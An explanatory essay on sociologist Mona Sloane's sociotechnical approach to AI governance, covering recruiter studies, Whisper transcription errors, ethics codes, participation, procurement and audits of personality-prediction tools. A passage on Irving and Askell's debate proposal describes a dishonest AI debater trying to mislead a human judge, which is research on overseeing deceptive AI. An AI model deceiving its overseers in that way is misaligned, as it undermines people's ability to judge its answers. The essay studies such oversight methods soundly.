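# Mona Sloane's sociotechnical approach to AI governance and accountability

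## What does Mona Sloane mean when she says AI's risks are social?

Mona Sloane is a sociologist who studies how people design, use and regulate artificial intelligence. She received her doctorate from the London School of Economics in 2017. The early publications listed in her *Curriculum Vitae* (Sloane, 2025) are mostly about design and inequality, including several on street lighting and social housing in Britain. She then held posts at New York University and a fellowship at the University of Tübingen's AI centre, where she studied how German start-ups put ethics into practice. She is now an assistant professor of data science and media studies at the University of Virginia, where she runs the Sloane Lab, which the university describes as studying "AI as a social phenomenon". Her book *Predicted*, published in 2026, grew out of the same work.

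Sloane argues that the harms of AI arise from social practices, organisations and power as well as from code, so changing the code alone cannot remove them. This is why she distrusts corporate ethics codes and wants audits of hiring tools to examine more than the tools' outputs.

Sloane's argument depends on three terms. A sociotechnical system is made up of people, organisations, rules and technology so interdependent that nobody can understand or govern one part alone. Hospital transcription, for example, involves the microphone, the speech model, the doctor who signs the note and the rule about what goes into a patient's record. A social practice is a routine activity, such as recruiting or labelling data, with its shared know-how, tools and meanings. Simpson, Ermovick and Sloane (2025), in *Human Resource Management and AI*, borrow this idea from the sociologist Elizabeth Shove and apply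 it to recruiters, whose tools include candidate databases and whose know-how includes reading people. A technical fix is an attempt to solve a social problem only by changing a model, its data or a metric. Sloane does not object to changing models as part of a solution.

People often run together three claims that this position contains:

1. Design: people build AI systems, and their assumptions go into what they build. HireVue, which sells interviewing software, advertises that employers can use it to validate the skills a job requires. As Simpson and colleagues point out, that takes for granted that such tests predict how well someone will do the job, which they often don't.
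2. Use: the effects of a system depend on the organisation that uses it. A ranking of applicants does one thing in an office where recruiters treat it as a suggestion and another where they read only the top twenty names.
3. Power: the people with the least say over a system bear more of the harm. An employer chooses the software, and an applicant can rarely refuse it.

Any of these three claims could be true without the others. A model built on odd assumptions harms nobody if nobody acts on its output, and a well-made model can do damage if people use it carelessly. If errors fell evenly on rich and poor, employer and applicant, the power claim would be false even if the other two were true. The claims also need different evidence. Testing the design claim requires looking at how a system was made. For the use claim, it helps to compare workplaces, and for the power claim, one needs to know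 who was harmed and who could have prevented it. Two of Sloane's studies, one of recruiters and one of speech recognition, provide different parts of this evidence.

### Recruiters and AI search

Sloane's *Boolean Clashes* (2025), an opinion piece in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, is about low-volume recruiting, the search for people whose skills are scarce. Recruiters traditionally do this by writing a Boolean string, a query that joins keywords with AND, OR and NOT. A string such as *(Java OR Python) AND "team lead" NOT intern* returns only the profiles that fit it. If the results are poor, the recruiter changes one word and sees the effect. Writing good strings takes years of practice. According to Sloane, it is also how recruiters exercise their discretion over who counts as the right candidate.

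AI-driven search breaks the link between the search string and the result. The engine returns profiles that are statistically likely to suit, based on the query and on factors the recruiter cannot see, such as earlier searches. In Sloane's example, a recruiter enters "New York City" because the new employee has to live there for tax reasons. The top results include people in Hoboken, New Jersey, and a few hours later the same string brings up people in the Hudson Valley. The recruiter can keep changing keywords but can no longer learn anything from the changes.

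Recruiters know that the search engine records their behaviour and that the record affects later results, so some try to confuse it. They run many different search strings, save everything in a spreadsheet and go through it by hand. Some guess at a candidate's gender or race from an address or a university to keep the pool diverse. The software narrows what recruiters can decide, and their evasions become part of the data it learns from. The workaround also takes up time the software was supposed to save. I think the essay's most important point for regulators is that the workaround moves some sensitive judgements about gender and race into a private spreadsheet, where a bias test of the search engine would never find them.

 

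An opinion piece has little room for methods, and this one gives no sample size. Simpson and colleagues describe the wider interview research, which included more than 100 conversations between 2021 and 2025 with recruiters, other human resources staff and developers of their software in five countries. Each conversation lasted 30 to 90 minutes. A technical recruiter said that no new AI tool had come "anywhere close to being as useful" for finding candidates as Boolean operators. A sales director at a staffing agency complained that ranking tools reward whoever has stuffed the most keywords into a résumé. A former corporate recruiter said he had "no calibration of whether it's working the way it should".

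This is decent evidence for the claim about use, because it shows skilled people adapting a tool to fit their work. NYU Tandon's *Better transparency* summarises similar evidence from an earlier stage of the project, which found that recruiters typically double-checked LinkedIn's rankings and often went back to change their keywords.

But the interviewees were describing their own behaviour, and software that ranks candidates threatens their standing as recruiters. Simpson and colleagues concede that much of what recruiters do rests on gut feeling. The complaint that the software lacks nuance may be correct, or it may be what people in any skilled trade say about automation. The interviews also provide no comparison between firms that use the same tool, and no record of who got hired. When Sloane concludes that the clash "enables continued employment bias", she has shown one way this could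 happen, but not how often it does.

On power, the study shows that employers often require recruiters to use these systems, but its interviewees do not include applicants, who have the most to lose. It offers even less evidence on design, because recruiters mostly have to guess how the engine works. Part of the clash even looks technically fixable, because a strict location filter would keep Hoboken out of the results, but that would not settle whether a recruiter may overrule the ranking.

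### Invented text in speech transcripts

The other study, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), is almost entirely quantitative. A team of five, including Sloane, tested Whisper, a speech recognition system that OpenAI released in September 2022. Whisper sometimes writes sentences that nobody spoke, an error that engineers call hallucination. The team wanted to know how often this happened, how harmful the sentences were, and whether it affected some speakers more than others.

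The researchers took recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group who don't. Aphasia is a language disorder that usually follows a stroke or other brain injury. They cut the speech into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text tended to change between runs, while correct text stayed the same. So the team flagged segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and ran longer than the human transcript, then checked these by hand. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in April and one about egg wash in May. The method missed any invented text that was identical in both runs, so the count is probably too low.

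Whisper invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the team classed as harmful: violence or sexual innuendo, made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or phrases that made the text seem to come from a broadcaster or website. After a sentence about calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added one about a "blood-soaked stroller". The two groups compared as follows:

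| | Speakers with aphasia | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Segments tested | 5,335 | 7,805 |
| Segments with invented text, spring 2023 | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| The same, in a demographically matched subset | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Average share of the recording without speech | 41% | 15% |
| Faulty segments still faulty in December 2023 | 9 of 92 | 3 of 95 |

The gap of half a percentage point is statistically significant (p = 0.019). The paper attributes it to pauses, because people with aphasia pause more and Whisper tends to fill silence with words. A logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an invention, partly supports this. A larger share of silence raised the odds, but so did a larger number of words, and speakers with aphasia say fewer words per segment (12 against 16). When the group averages are put into the paper's coefficients, the extra silence raises the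 odds by about 28% and the lower word count reduces them by about 20%, so the two effects nearly cancel. Aphasia itself is associated with about 44% higher odds in the regression, but this just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. So pauses do trigger inventions, but they probably don't account for the whole gap.

These error rates predate OpenAI's late November 2023 update to Whisper. When the team reran the 187 faulty segments in December, only 12 still produced invented text. Later work has confirmed that Whisper is prone to inventing text when no one is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which a newer version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. On a different set of such clips, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and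 Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.88% for the same model. They brought that down to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activations, which slightly reduced accuracy on real speech. The two starting figures differ too much for either to be quoted as "the" error rate.

The 2024 paper's claim that the problem was specific to OpenAI has held up less well. The team reported no comparable inventions from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI or Rev AI in the 187 segments on which Whisper had already failed, but that is not a neutral sample. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, had people check seven models' transcripts of company earnings calls. Three of the models were made by Nvidia and the rest were versions of Whisper. All seven invented text, at rates from 21.4% to 43.8% of clips. The researchers picked clips on which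 the models disagreed, so everyday rates will be much lower.

The best follow-up on the gap between speakers is *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), by the same five authors. It compared six commercial systems on word error rate, the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words spoken. Every system did worse for speakers with aphasia, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Microsoft's error rate was 17% for speakers with aphasia and 9% for those without, while Rev AI's, the best of the six, was 12% and 6%. The transcripts date from October 2023, and Google has since released two successors to the model tested. The direction of the gap is well established for that generation of systems, but its size in late 2026 is uncertain.

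This offers some support for the claim about design. Whisper's tendency to add "Thank you for watching!" to the story of Cinderella suggests that online video shaped the model. The paper's evidence for this is circumstantial, because it cites reporting that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe YouTube videos for training GPT-4, a different model. Scoring provides a better example. To calculate a word error rate, someone must first decide whether "um", stutters and repeated words count as speech. Mei and colleagues found that speech companies make this choice without consulting the people whose speech it affects, and that a different choice can change the result of an audit. They surveyed seven people with aphasia about their experiences and preferences, which is a start, but far too few to represent everyone with the condition.

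The Whisper study contains almost no evidence about how people use the tool. The researchers sent archived recordings to a commercial service. They did not observe clinics, courts or employers using it, and the consequences they describe in those places are hypothetical. Many people could still be affected. Fortune (2024) reported that people had downloaded one version of Whisper more than 4.2 million times in a month, and Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, write that AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes from recorded consultations, already cover millions of patient visits. But these figures don't show whether doctors catch false sentences before signing the notes.

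A higher error rate for one group shows that the errors fall unequally, but it doesn't prove the claim about power either, because the cause could be entirely acoustic. Mei and colleagues get closer when they note that aphasia often impairs writing and typing as well, so people who have it depend more on voice tools, have fewer alternatives when these fail, and are harmed more by the same error. To establish the power claim in full, someone would have to follow a transcript through an institution and find out who chose the software, whether the patient could object, and who had the authority to correct the record.

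Measurement and engineering still matter in all of this work. *Careless Whisper* uses repeated trials, matched samples and a regression, and its recommendations are both social and technical: warn users that transcripts may contain invented text, involve people with aphasia in design, change the default settings to reduce randomness, and find the technical cause. A technical fix, OpenAI's own update, cleared up 175 of the 187 faulty segments. Nine of the remaining 12 came from speakers with aphasia, a number too small to prove much but enough to justify checking who is still affected after average performance improves.

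## Why does she think ethics codes, value alignment and public participation fall short?

A company whose AI system harms some people more than others can repair the model, but it can also publish a code of ethics, train the model on human values, or invite the public to help. Sloane distrusts these other three responses, largely because a company can adopt any of them and still keep full control over what it builds.

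### "Ethics" as a word and as a routine

In 2018 European governments were competing to fund AI and promising that it would be ethical. Britain's £1 billion AI deal came with a new centre for data ethics, and DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, had recently opened an ethics unit. In *Making artificial intelligence socially just*, a short essay for a London School of Economics blog, Sloane objected that the key words had no settled meaning. In machine learning, "bias" means that data differ systematically from the population they should represent, while in law it means that a decision-maker is prejudiced for or against one side. An accurate record of whom a firm hired over twenty years is unbiased in the statistical sense, even if prejudiced managers made every hiring decision.

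Sloane argues that talk of ethics and bias can leave out the causes, so better definitions would not satisfy her. For example, a firm can rebalance a dataset without asking why the data was skewed. She wants the discussion to include historic discrimination, working conditions in the factories that supply the AI industry, and the concentration of expertise in a few countries. She also objects to leaving the subject to engineers, cognitive scientists and moral philosophers. She writes that ethics and values are "something people do (with or without machines)", and that nobody can code them into AI as abstract concepts.

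The essay gives no example of an ethics code that crowded out a better remedy. In it, Sloane also asks for frameworks of ethics and bias that are firm enough to act on, which is in tension with her criticism of ethics codes because a framework is itself a written statement of values. The most sensible reading is that written rules can guide what people do but can't replace it, so someone has to look at what people do.

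Sloane and Zakrzewski (2022) had held 64 interviews for *German AI Start-Ups and “AI Ethics”* by December 2021, all but four in German. Founders and co-founders made up 64% of the interviewees and employees 30%, and the rest came from start-up associations and accelerators. In one exercise, interviewees pictured their company as a set of connected spheres and stuck imaginary notes marked "ethics" wherever ethics played a role. The researchers identified ten principles in the transcripts and describe the two most prominent, *Mitbestimmung* (co-determination) and *Verantwortung* (responsibility).

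*Mitbestimmung* meant that employees had a say in company decisions. At a start-up that sold computer vision to manufacturers, staff wanted to be able to refuse military clients. Management set up an ethics council of one employee, one doctoral candidate and one student. The council surveyed the staff and built an "ethics matrix", a spreadsheet in which employees scored each prospective client. The company accepted clients whose average score fell below a threshold, discussed those just above it and rejected the extreme cases. The founders still effectively made every decision. They also had a commercial motive for offering participation, because they needed talented young people who would work for less. One founder said the company had to offer free beer, cereal "and also participation" to create an environment people liked.

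German law has provided for elected works councils since 1952, and also did before the Nazi era. Start-up employees tend not to have unions, so they get a custom with the same name. The vote on clients looks like co-determination, but the founders granted it and could presumably withdraw it.

Companies also used *Verantwortung* (responsibility) to mean that individuals should speak up if something felt wrong. Some had working groups that met over lunch, and one group raised the risk of injury from the sensors on automatic doors. The word also covered compliance with data protection law and the need to look reliable to clients and investors. Sloane and Zakrzewski conclude that ethics in these firms arose "not altruistically" but to meet business needs.

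This supports the suspicion raised in the 2018 essay, though it also shows that ethics routines had some effect, at least on which clients a firm took. Neither principle, as the researchers describe it, gives a formal say to the people the software is used on. The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is, since companies that already cared about ethics were more likely to volunteer. The pandemic also kept the researchers from observing offices as planned, so the study records what people said they did. It can't show whether a start-up with an ethics matrix builds less harmful products.

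Technology companies that rely on employees to raise ethics concerns also expose them to great personal risk, especially those from marginalised backgrounds, as Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. One of the German interviewees described an ethics working group that attracted women and queer employees, whom the interviewee thought AI was most likely to harm. Raising concerns may therefore be riskiest for the employees who have the most reason to do it.

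Sloane and Zakrzewski advise fitting new fairness tools into a company's existing routines, because the tools "stick" better that way. This is sensible advice about organisations, but it is slightly awkward for Sloane's wider argument, because if a routine exists to attract staff and reassure clients, a tool that fits it may end up serving the same purposes. They acknowledge some of this danger when they write that studying practices does not absolve powerful actors and ask for more work on power.

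### Can anyone encode human values?

Value alignment, the aim of making AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions, seems to require what the 2018 essay called impossible. In *AI's social sciences deficit*, a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Sloane and Moss (2019) noted that technologists were asking social scientists for help with ethics, safety and alignment, but complained that the technologists mostly wanted quantitative methods. They wanted researchers to use qualitative methods too, because AI fails people in real life and not in a lab.

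They cite *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, in which Irving and Askell (2019) ask for a rather different kind of help. Like Sloane, Irving and Askell think human values are too complex for simple rules, so they propose learning values from examples. Developers ask people many questions about which action or outcome is better, train a model on the answers, and use that model to steer the AI system. But people answer badly because they have biases, lack specialist knowledge and get tired of long arguments.

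One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the more truthful and useful one. The hope is that an honest debater can always expose a liar, which would make honesty the winning strategy. AI in 2019 could not argue in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell suggested replacing the machines with people and testing debate as a social science experiment. In an informal trial, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. Each debater could reveal one pixel, and the honest one usually won.

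A trial on theoretical computer science went worse. A layperson judged the liar to be honest after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next trial, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout. The failed trial helps Sloane and Moss's case. Counting wins would have shown that honesty lost, but finding out why meant learning what the judge had been thinking, and qualitative researchers are trained to do that kind of work. Irving and Askell's list of relevant fields includes experimental psychology and law but omits sociology and anthropology.

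The deeper disagreement is about where values are. Irving and Askell mostly treat values as something a person has and better questions could bring out. Their ideal is the answer someone would give with unlimited time, full knowledge and no bias, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They know this ideal is shaky, and accept that correct answers may differ between communities and that no learned model of values will apply everywhere. When people disagree, they would have the system choose an action that is reasonable either way, or wait and let people deliberate. Waiting is often wise when acting could be catastrophic, but in recruiting it leaves existing habits in place, and Sloane would want to know whom those habits favour.

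Since 2019 the laboratories have made the encoding claim much harder to defend by training models on human judgements, much as Irving and Askell proposed, and on written principles. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes one such document, which combines background values with explicit rules. The company uses it for training, evaluation and governance, and has revised it repeatedly since 2024. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which covers an earlier revision, OpenAI reported that its models followed the document significantly better than its best system from the previous May, but still had plenty of room to improve.

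A model can take a value such as tact into account without anyone reducing it to a formula. Its training text contains countless examples of people being tactful and tactless, so it can identify a joke as unsuitable for a funeral. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) presents a theoretical version of this point. Older systems relied on thin descriptions, numbers that strip an activity of its context, such as a patient's rating of four out of five. Large language models can also handle thick descriptions, verbal accounts that keep the context, such as the patient's explanation of what went wrong on the ward. This is a position paper, so it relies more on argument than on measurement. But if "cannot be coded" meant that machines could not take context into account, the objection is mostly out of date.

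Sloane's criticism is more convincing as a point about authority. Testing whether a model follows its written principles doesn't show whether the principles are good or whether the people affected would accept them. Irving and Askell deliberately focused on one individual's values because even that was hard enough, but a company with a single rulebook for users worldwide can't set aside the problem of handling a group's values. OpenAI's revisions fit Sloane's view that values change as people live by them, but OpenAI decides when to revise and what to change.

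AI labs have also started to collect evidence closer to the qualitative kind that Sloane and Moss asked for. Anthropic, for example, used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 people, in 159 countries and 70 languages, about their hopes for AI. Cotter, De and Kumar, writing for *The Conversation*, question whether this is fully qualitative research, since an AI interviewer can't connect with people as a human researcher does. Even if it could, interviewing people does not give them any control.

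### Participation without power

Sloane's most detailed argument about control concerns participatory design, which began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when workers helped to design the technology they would use. By 2020 machine learning researchers hoped to borrow the idea. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned them against "participation-washing", the presentation of unpaid, token or powerless involvement as real participation. They distinguish three forms of participation and make a recommendation for each:

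- Work: people produce the data and corrections on which AI depends, often without knowing it. Photographers and paid labellers made ImageNet, the image collection behind much of modern image recognition. Someone who solves a reCAPTCHA puzzle or uses Google Maps contributes too. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, offer a way out and pay those who take part.
- Consultation: an organisation holds a workshop or a hackathon, hears people out and moves on. Some cities require such workshops before they approve building projects, and the events can turn into theatre. The recommendation is to design each consultation for its particular setting, make room for marginalised groups and document what happened.
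- Justice: designers form long partnerships with the people affected, who gain real influence over the result. Sloane and colleagues include resistance here, such as the tenants in Brooklyn who fought their landlord's plan for facial recognition. They ask that such partnerships be genuine and long term, and that companies share knowledge even when the product is proprietary.

Sloane and her colleagues' central argument is that participation conflicts with the way technology companies expand. A company hopes to sell its product in new markets without a matching rise in costs, and machine learning seems to make this possible because a model trained on one set of data can make predictions elsewhere. But data come from a particular place and time, so some of the model's generalisations fail in a new setting, and users there live with the errors or correct them for free. Suppose a firm consults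 recruiters in New York and then sells its tool in Munich. It will have learned little about German hiring from the New York workshops, and holding new ones would add costs it had planned to avoid. Sloane and her colleagues therefore want firms to set aside money for participation as a product spreads.

This is convincing as an argument about cost. In their revised version of 2022, Sloane and colleagues go further and call participation "necessarily extractive" in the design, development and deployment of machine learning. If that were literally true, none of the three recommendations could work. They also softened another passage. In 2020 they wrote that the "extractive and oppressive" logic of machine learning seemed to make just products impossible, but in 2022 they called the logic "often oppressive" and limited the claim to corporate settings. The argument about cost supports only the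 milder position that participation in every new setting makes a product less profitable and that firms will be tempted to skip it.

They also propose a database of design failures from every sector, especially failed attempts at participation. Users could search it by social factors such as race and class, and it would include people whom designers left out and people who refused to be counted. The idea is appealing because organisations rarely publicise consultations that went wrong. But that would also make the database hard to fill, and Sloane and colleagues do not explain who would submit the failures.

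### The case for participation

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, share the worry about participation-washing but want participation in AI to grow. Six of the seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, so they had a professional stake in the idea, though they also criticise companies. They reject the broad definition that Sloane's group uses. They argue that people must know they are participating for it to count as participation, and that labour differs from consultation. Calling data labellers participants draws attention to what developers owe them, but an employment contract may be more useful to a labeller. The remedies Sloane and colleagues propose for labellers, consent and pay, are mostly what one would demand for workers.

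Their best evidence for participation comes from two language projects. Masakhane, an online community of more than 400 people from over 20 countries, built translation systems for African languages. Anyone could join, roles were fluid and members voted on meeting agendas. One Masakhane project produced 46 benchmarks, covering translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days. They then refused to share the data with outside companies, arguing that Māori people should build and benefit from any tools made with it.

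These cases show that participation in machine learning can be genuine, but they have little in common with an ordinary commercial product. Masakhane shared its work openly, and Birhane and colleagues admit that companies could profit from it without helping the speakers. The Māori avoided this by keeping control and saying no to companies. Participation worked best when participants had the power that Sloane says is usually missing, and when there were limits on how far the results could spread.

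Researchers have since found little of that power inside companies. For *Going public* (2023), researchers working with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies the social effects of data and AI, interviewed 12 industry practitioners and experts on public engagement. They found a piecemeal approach that gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the laboratories. Twelve interviews is a small sample, but Corsi, Melis and colleagues (2025) drew on a wider literature in *From inclusion to illusion* and also describe participation in AI as largely consultative. They suggest judging any project by its power relations, goals, actors and arenas.

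General-purpose models make the problem of scale worse. Bondre, in an overview for the Institute for Ethics in AI in Munich, draws on research suggesting that affected communities can hardly shape a model meant for every use. A version later adapted for a local purpose may keep the original biases. She also notes that participatory projects can rarely end with a decision not to build the system. In Danish job centres, data scientists set out to profile individuals, while caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions within the organisation. Her positive example is a project on gender-based killings, in which activists who record such deaths helped define the problem, collect the data and evaluate the models.

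OpenAI has tried to involve the public in writing the rules for a general-purpose model. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. The respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they disagreed.

By Sloane's criteria, OpenAI's survey was still a consultation, and it took little account of context. Surveying a thousand people across the world can't reveal much about what patients in one country or job applicants in another need from a model. OpenAI compared their views with rules it had already written, so respondents could prompt amendments but had no part in the drafting. OpenAI said in its announcement that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, but the company chose which disagreements to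 act on. A standing panel with a budget, access to information and a vote on the rules would come much closer to Sloane's idea of justice.

Birhane and colleagues argue that participation run by a private company can't replace democratic politics, particularly on matters of major public concern. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* similarly argues against relying on orderly corporate consultations. People also need a way to contest the company's decisions, and the company has to account for how it resolves disagreements.

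## How would she hold AI systems to account?

Sloane's proposals for accountability start before an organisation buys any software. Suppose an employer gets thousands of applications, and a vendor offers a tool that scores each applicant's personality from a résumé. The employer has to decide whether to buy the tool, whether its scores mean anything, who should check it, and what recruiters need to know to use it. Sloane has written about each of these decisions, usually with co-authors.

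### Questions for the buyer

Sloane, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote *AI and Procurement* (2021) for American public agencies, which, unlike private employers, have to serve everyone. Their main worry applies to both. A vendor chooses the training data, the people it tests the system on and the system's goal, and a customer who buys the product off the shelf accepts all of those choices, often without knowing what they are.

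Their example is a system that the US Department of Agriculture sought in 2002 to detect food stamp fraud. It flagged large purchases made minutes apart and purchases for even-dollar amounts. The department then barred a number of grocery stores in Muslim East African communities from accepting food stamps. In fact, the customers tended to shop in groups and buy a lot of meat to freeze. The vendor had assumed that unusual spending meant fraud, and an agency that treats AI like any other office software is unlikely to question such an assumption.

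The primer groups its questions under six "tension points". Most are addressed to people reforming public purchasing, but an employer could put them to a vendor, or to itself, roughly like this:

- Definitions: what would count as success? A tool can be good at finding people who resemble current staff and bad at finding people who can do the job.
- Process: when will someone assess the risks, and will they do it again once the tool is in use? Some faults appear only then.
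- Incentives: who benefits from a quick purchase? Purchasing staff rarely get any reward for slowing one down.
- Institutional structures: will the person who signs the contract still be there when the problems show up?
- Technology infrastructure: what must the vendor disclose about its data and model, and how hard would it be to remove the tool later?
- Liabilities: who pays if the tool discriminates, especially if one of the vendor's suppliers built the faulty part?

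These are good questions, but a buyer needs some bargaining power to get answers. A large city can make disclosure a condition of the contract, while a firm with 50 employees will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Sloane and colleagues warn against believing that procurement alone can change how companies design AI. They also note that vendors sometimes create the need they offer to meet, and that large suppliers have begun to sell algorithmic audits to agencies that already buy their other services.

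### Is the premise sound?

Audits of hiring software mostly check whether a tool treats demographic groups equally. In *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) argue that auditors should also check whether the theory behind the tool is sound. Some products claim to judge a candidate's trustworthiness from facial expressions in a video interview. Such a product might work as designed and give men and women the same average score, but still be worthless because the theory that faces reveal character has largely failed scientific testing.

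What is missing is called construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Personality is a construct, meaning that a tester can't observe it directly and has to infer it from something else. The employer in the example relies on two inferences, from the résumé to the applicant's personality and from personality to job performance. Either inference could be wrong, and comparing scores by race and sex would not reveal the error.

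Sloane and her co-authors propose a matrix with seven entries to bring these inferences into the open. The auditor records the tool's name, the stage of hiring at which it operates, its goal, its data and how it processes them. The sixth entry is the assumption that makes the tool seem useful, and the seventh is its "epistemological roots", or where that assumption came from and what critics have said about it. For Humantic AI, which predicts personality from résumés and social media profiles, the assumption is that personality is a good predictor of job fit. It comes from the theory that people have stable personality types.

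The stage of hiring matters because employers use several tools in sequence. If the software that invites people to apply contacts mostly men, an unbiased résumé ranker will still produce a list of mostly men.

The entry on roots is the weakest part of the matrix. Sloane and her co-authors trace Pymetrics, which scores applicants on computer games, to eugenics through the idea that ability is innate and tests can reveal it. That history is a reason to examine the product closely, but it doesn't show that the games fail to predict performance. An employer could use the games without believing that ability is innate. The entry on assumptions is more useful because an auditor can turn it into an experiment. If personality is stable, an applicant's score should not change when she saves her résumé in a different format.

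### The stability audit

Sloane and seven co-authors ran that experiment on Humantic AI and a competitor, Crystal, in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022). Both products score people on DiSC, a model with four traits: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness (Humantic AI calls the last one "calculativeness"). Humantic AI also scores the Big Five, traits that psychologists have studied much more. The DiSC website advises against using the scores for pre-employment screening.

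The team recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, of whom 89 supplied résumés and 92 supplied LinkedIn profiles. They made several versions of each résumé, changing one feature at a time where possible, and bought subscriptions to the software to score the résumés and profiles. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether the software ranked the students in the same order each time. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. Following a textbook on psychological measurement, the team set 0.90 as the minimum and 0.95 as the desirable standard for tests used to make decisions about individuals.

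The ranges below run from the least stable trait to the most stable:

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| LinkedIn profile used instead of the résumé | 0.233 to 0.526 | As low as 0.090 |
| Same résumé scored about a month later | Identical scores | 0.962 to 0.998 |
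| LinkedIn profile scored again after 7 to 10 months | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |

Crystal gave two students a steadiness score of around 30 for a plain-text résumé and around 60 for a PDF, and did the reverse for two others. Humantic AI looks better on file format, but the first row is not a fair comparison because the team tested Humantic AI on PDFs and Word files, and Crystal on PDFs and plain text.

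When a document contained both an email address and a LinkedIn link, Humantic AI permanently associated the two. It then returned the same personality for any document with that email address, even one that was otherwise blank. In one case it associated a student's LinkedIn profile with the email address of someone the student had listed as a reference. The company's opt-out option did not appear to work.

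The file format result is the easiest to interpret because nothing about the applicant had changed. The LinkedIn results are harder to interpret because a profile contains different information from a résumé and people edit their profiles over several months, so some of the score changes may reflect new text. Humantic AI also scored the résumés with and without added links about four months apart. Even so, both vendors let employers rank people using scores from different sources, which makes sense only if the source doesn't affect the score.

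The sample probably makes the tools look somewhat worse than they are. The students were similar to one another, and Crystal's median dominance score was 5 out of 100, so small changes in score could easily change how the students ranked. A more varied group would probably produce higher correlations, though hardly enough to raise 0.077 to 0.90. Rhea and colleagues chose similar students partly because real applicants for the same job are often similar too.

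Failing this test can show that a tool is unfit, but passing proves little, because software that scored people by the length of their surname would also be perfectly stable. The team did not test whether the scores predicted job performance, and the results apply to the products as they were in 2020 and 2021. The method is still useful to buyers. The subscriptions cost about $3,000 in total, so a large employer could afford to repeat the test before signing a contract.

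### Who runs the audit, and who acts on it?

In *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap* (2021), Sloane warned that "algorithmic audit" had no clear definition, so audits could become "toothless reputation polishers" or legitimise products based on pseudoscience. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* raises the same problem, since the term can cover anything from a company's self-assessment to an independent review.

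Internal auditors can see the data and the model and can interview the developers, but their employer wants a good result. External auditors are more credible but have less access. Rhea's team faced this trade-off a week into its study, when Humantic AI noticed the team's work and offered to collaborate. The team declined so that it could stay neutral, giving up possible access to the company's data and model.

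Paying an outside firm only partly solves the problem. In *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, Sloane and colleagues suggest that external auditors have to do good work to protect their reputation, even when the company they audit is paying. This seems optimistic, because auditors who depend on vendors for business also need a reputation among vendors, some of whom will prefer a lenient auditor. Sloane and her co-authors are more convincing when they ask for psychologists, social scientists and historians on audit teams, because a data scientist may have no reason to doubt that personality types exist.

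An audit also differs from an impact assessment. In *Assessing the Assessment*, Sloane and Moss (2023) treat them as complementary practices that produce different forms of accountability. Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, says that a system's creator carries out an assessment before putting the system into use, by examining the harm it might cause and documenting the findings. Auditors of the résumé tool would check its scores against stated criteria. The assessors would ask who might lose a job opportunity because of it, how those people could appeal, and whether to release it at all.

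Selbst points out that an impact assessment depends on the company's willingness to share information that only it has. Outside auditors can work without that cooperation, as Rhea's team did, but they can't interview the designers or make them change anything. Digital Government Hub's *Assembling Accountability* summarises a framework that lists public consultation and redress among ten components of a proper assessment. Redress is essential to Sloane's concern with power because a report doesn't help an applicant if nobody has to act on it.

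### What recruiters need to know

If the employer buys the tool anyway, its recruiters will need to understand the results. In *Introducing contextual transparency for automated decision systems* (2023), Sloane, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues argue that perfect transparency for everyone is impossible. They propose contextual transparency, which is disclosure designed for the needs of a particular group in a particular setting. Their example is LinkedIn Recruiter, the search tool whose results some of Sloane's interviewees double-checked by hand.

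As NYU Tandon describes it, the method has three steps. Social scientists first interview or survey the people who use the system, to learn how they work and what they need to know. Engineers then study what goes into the system and how it delivers its results. Finally, designers connect the disclosure to an outcome the users want, such as a more diverse pool of candidates.

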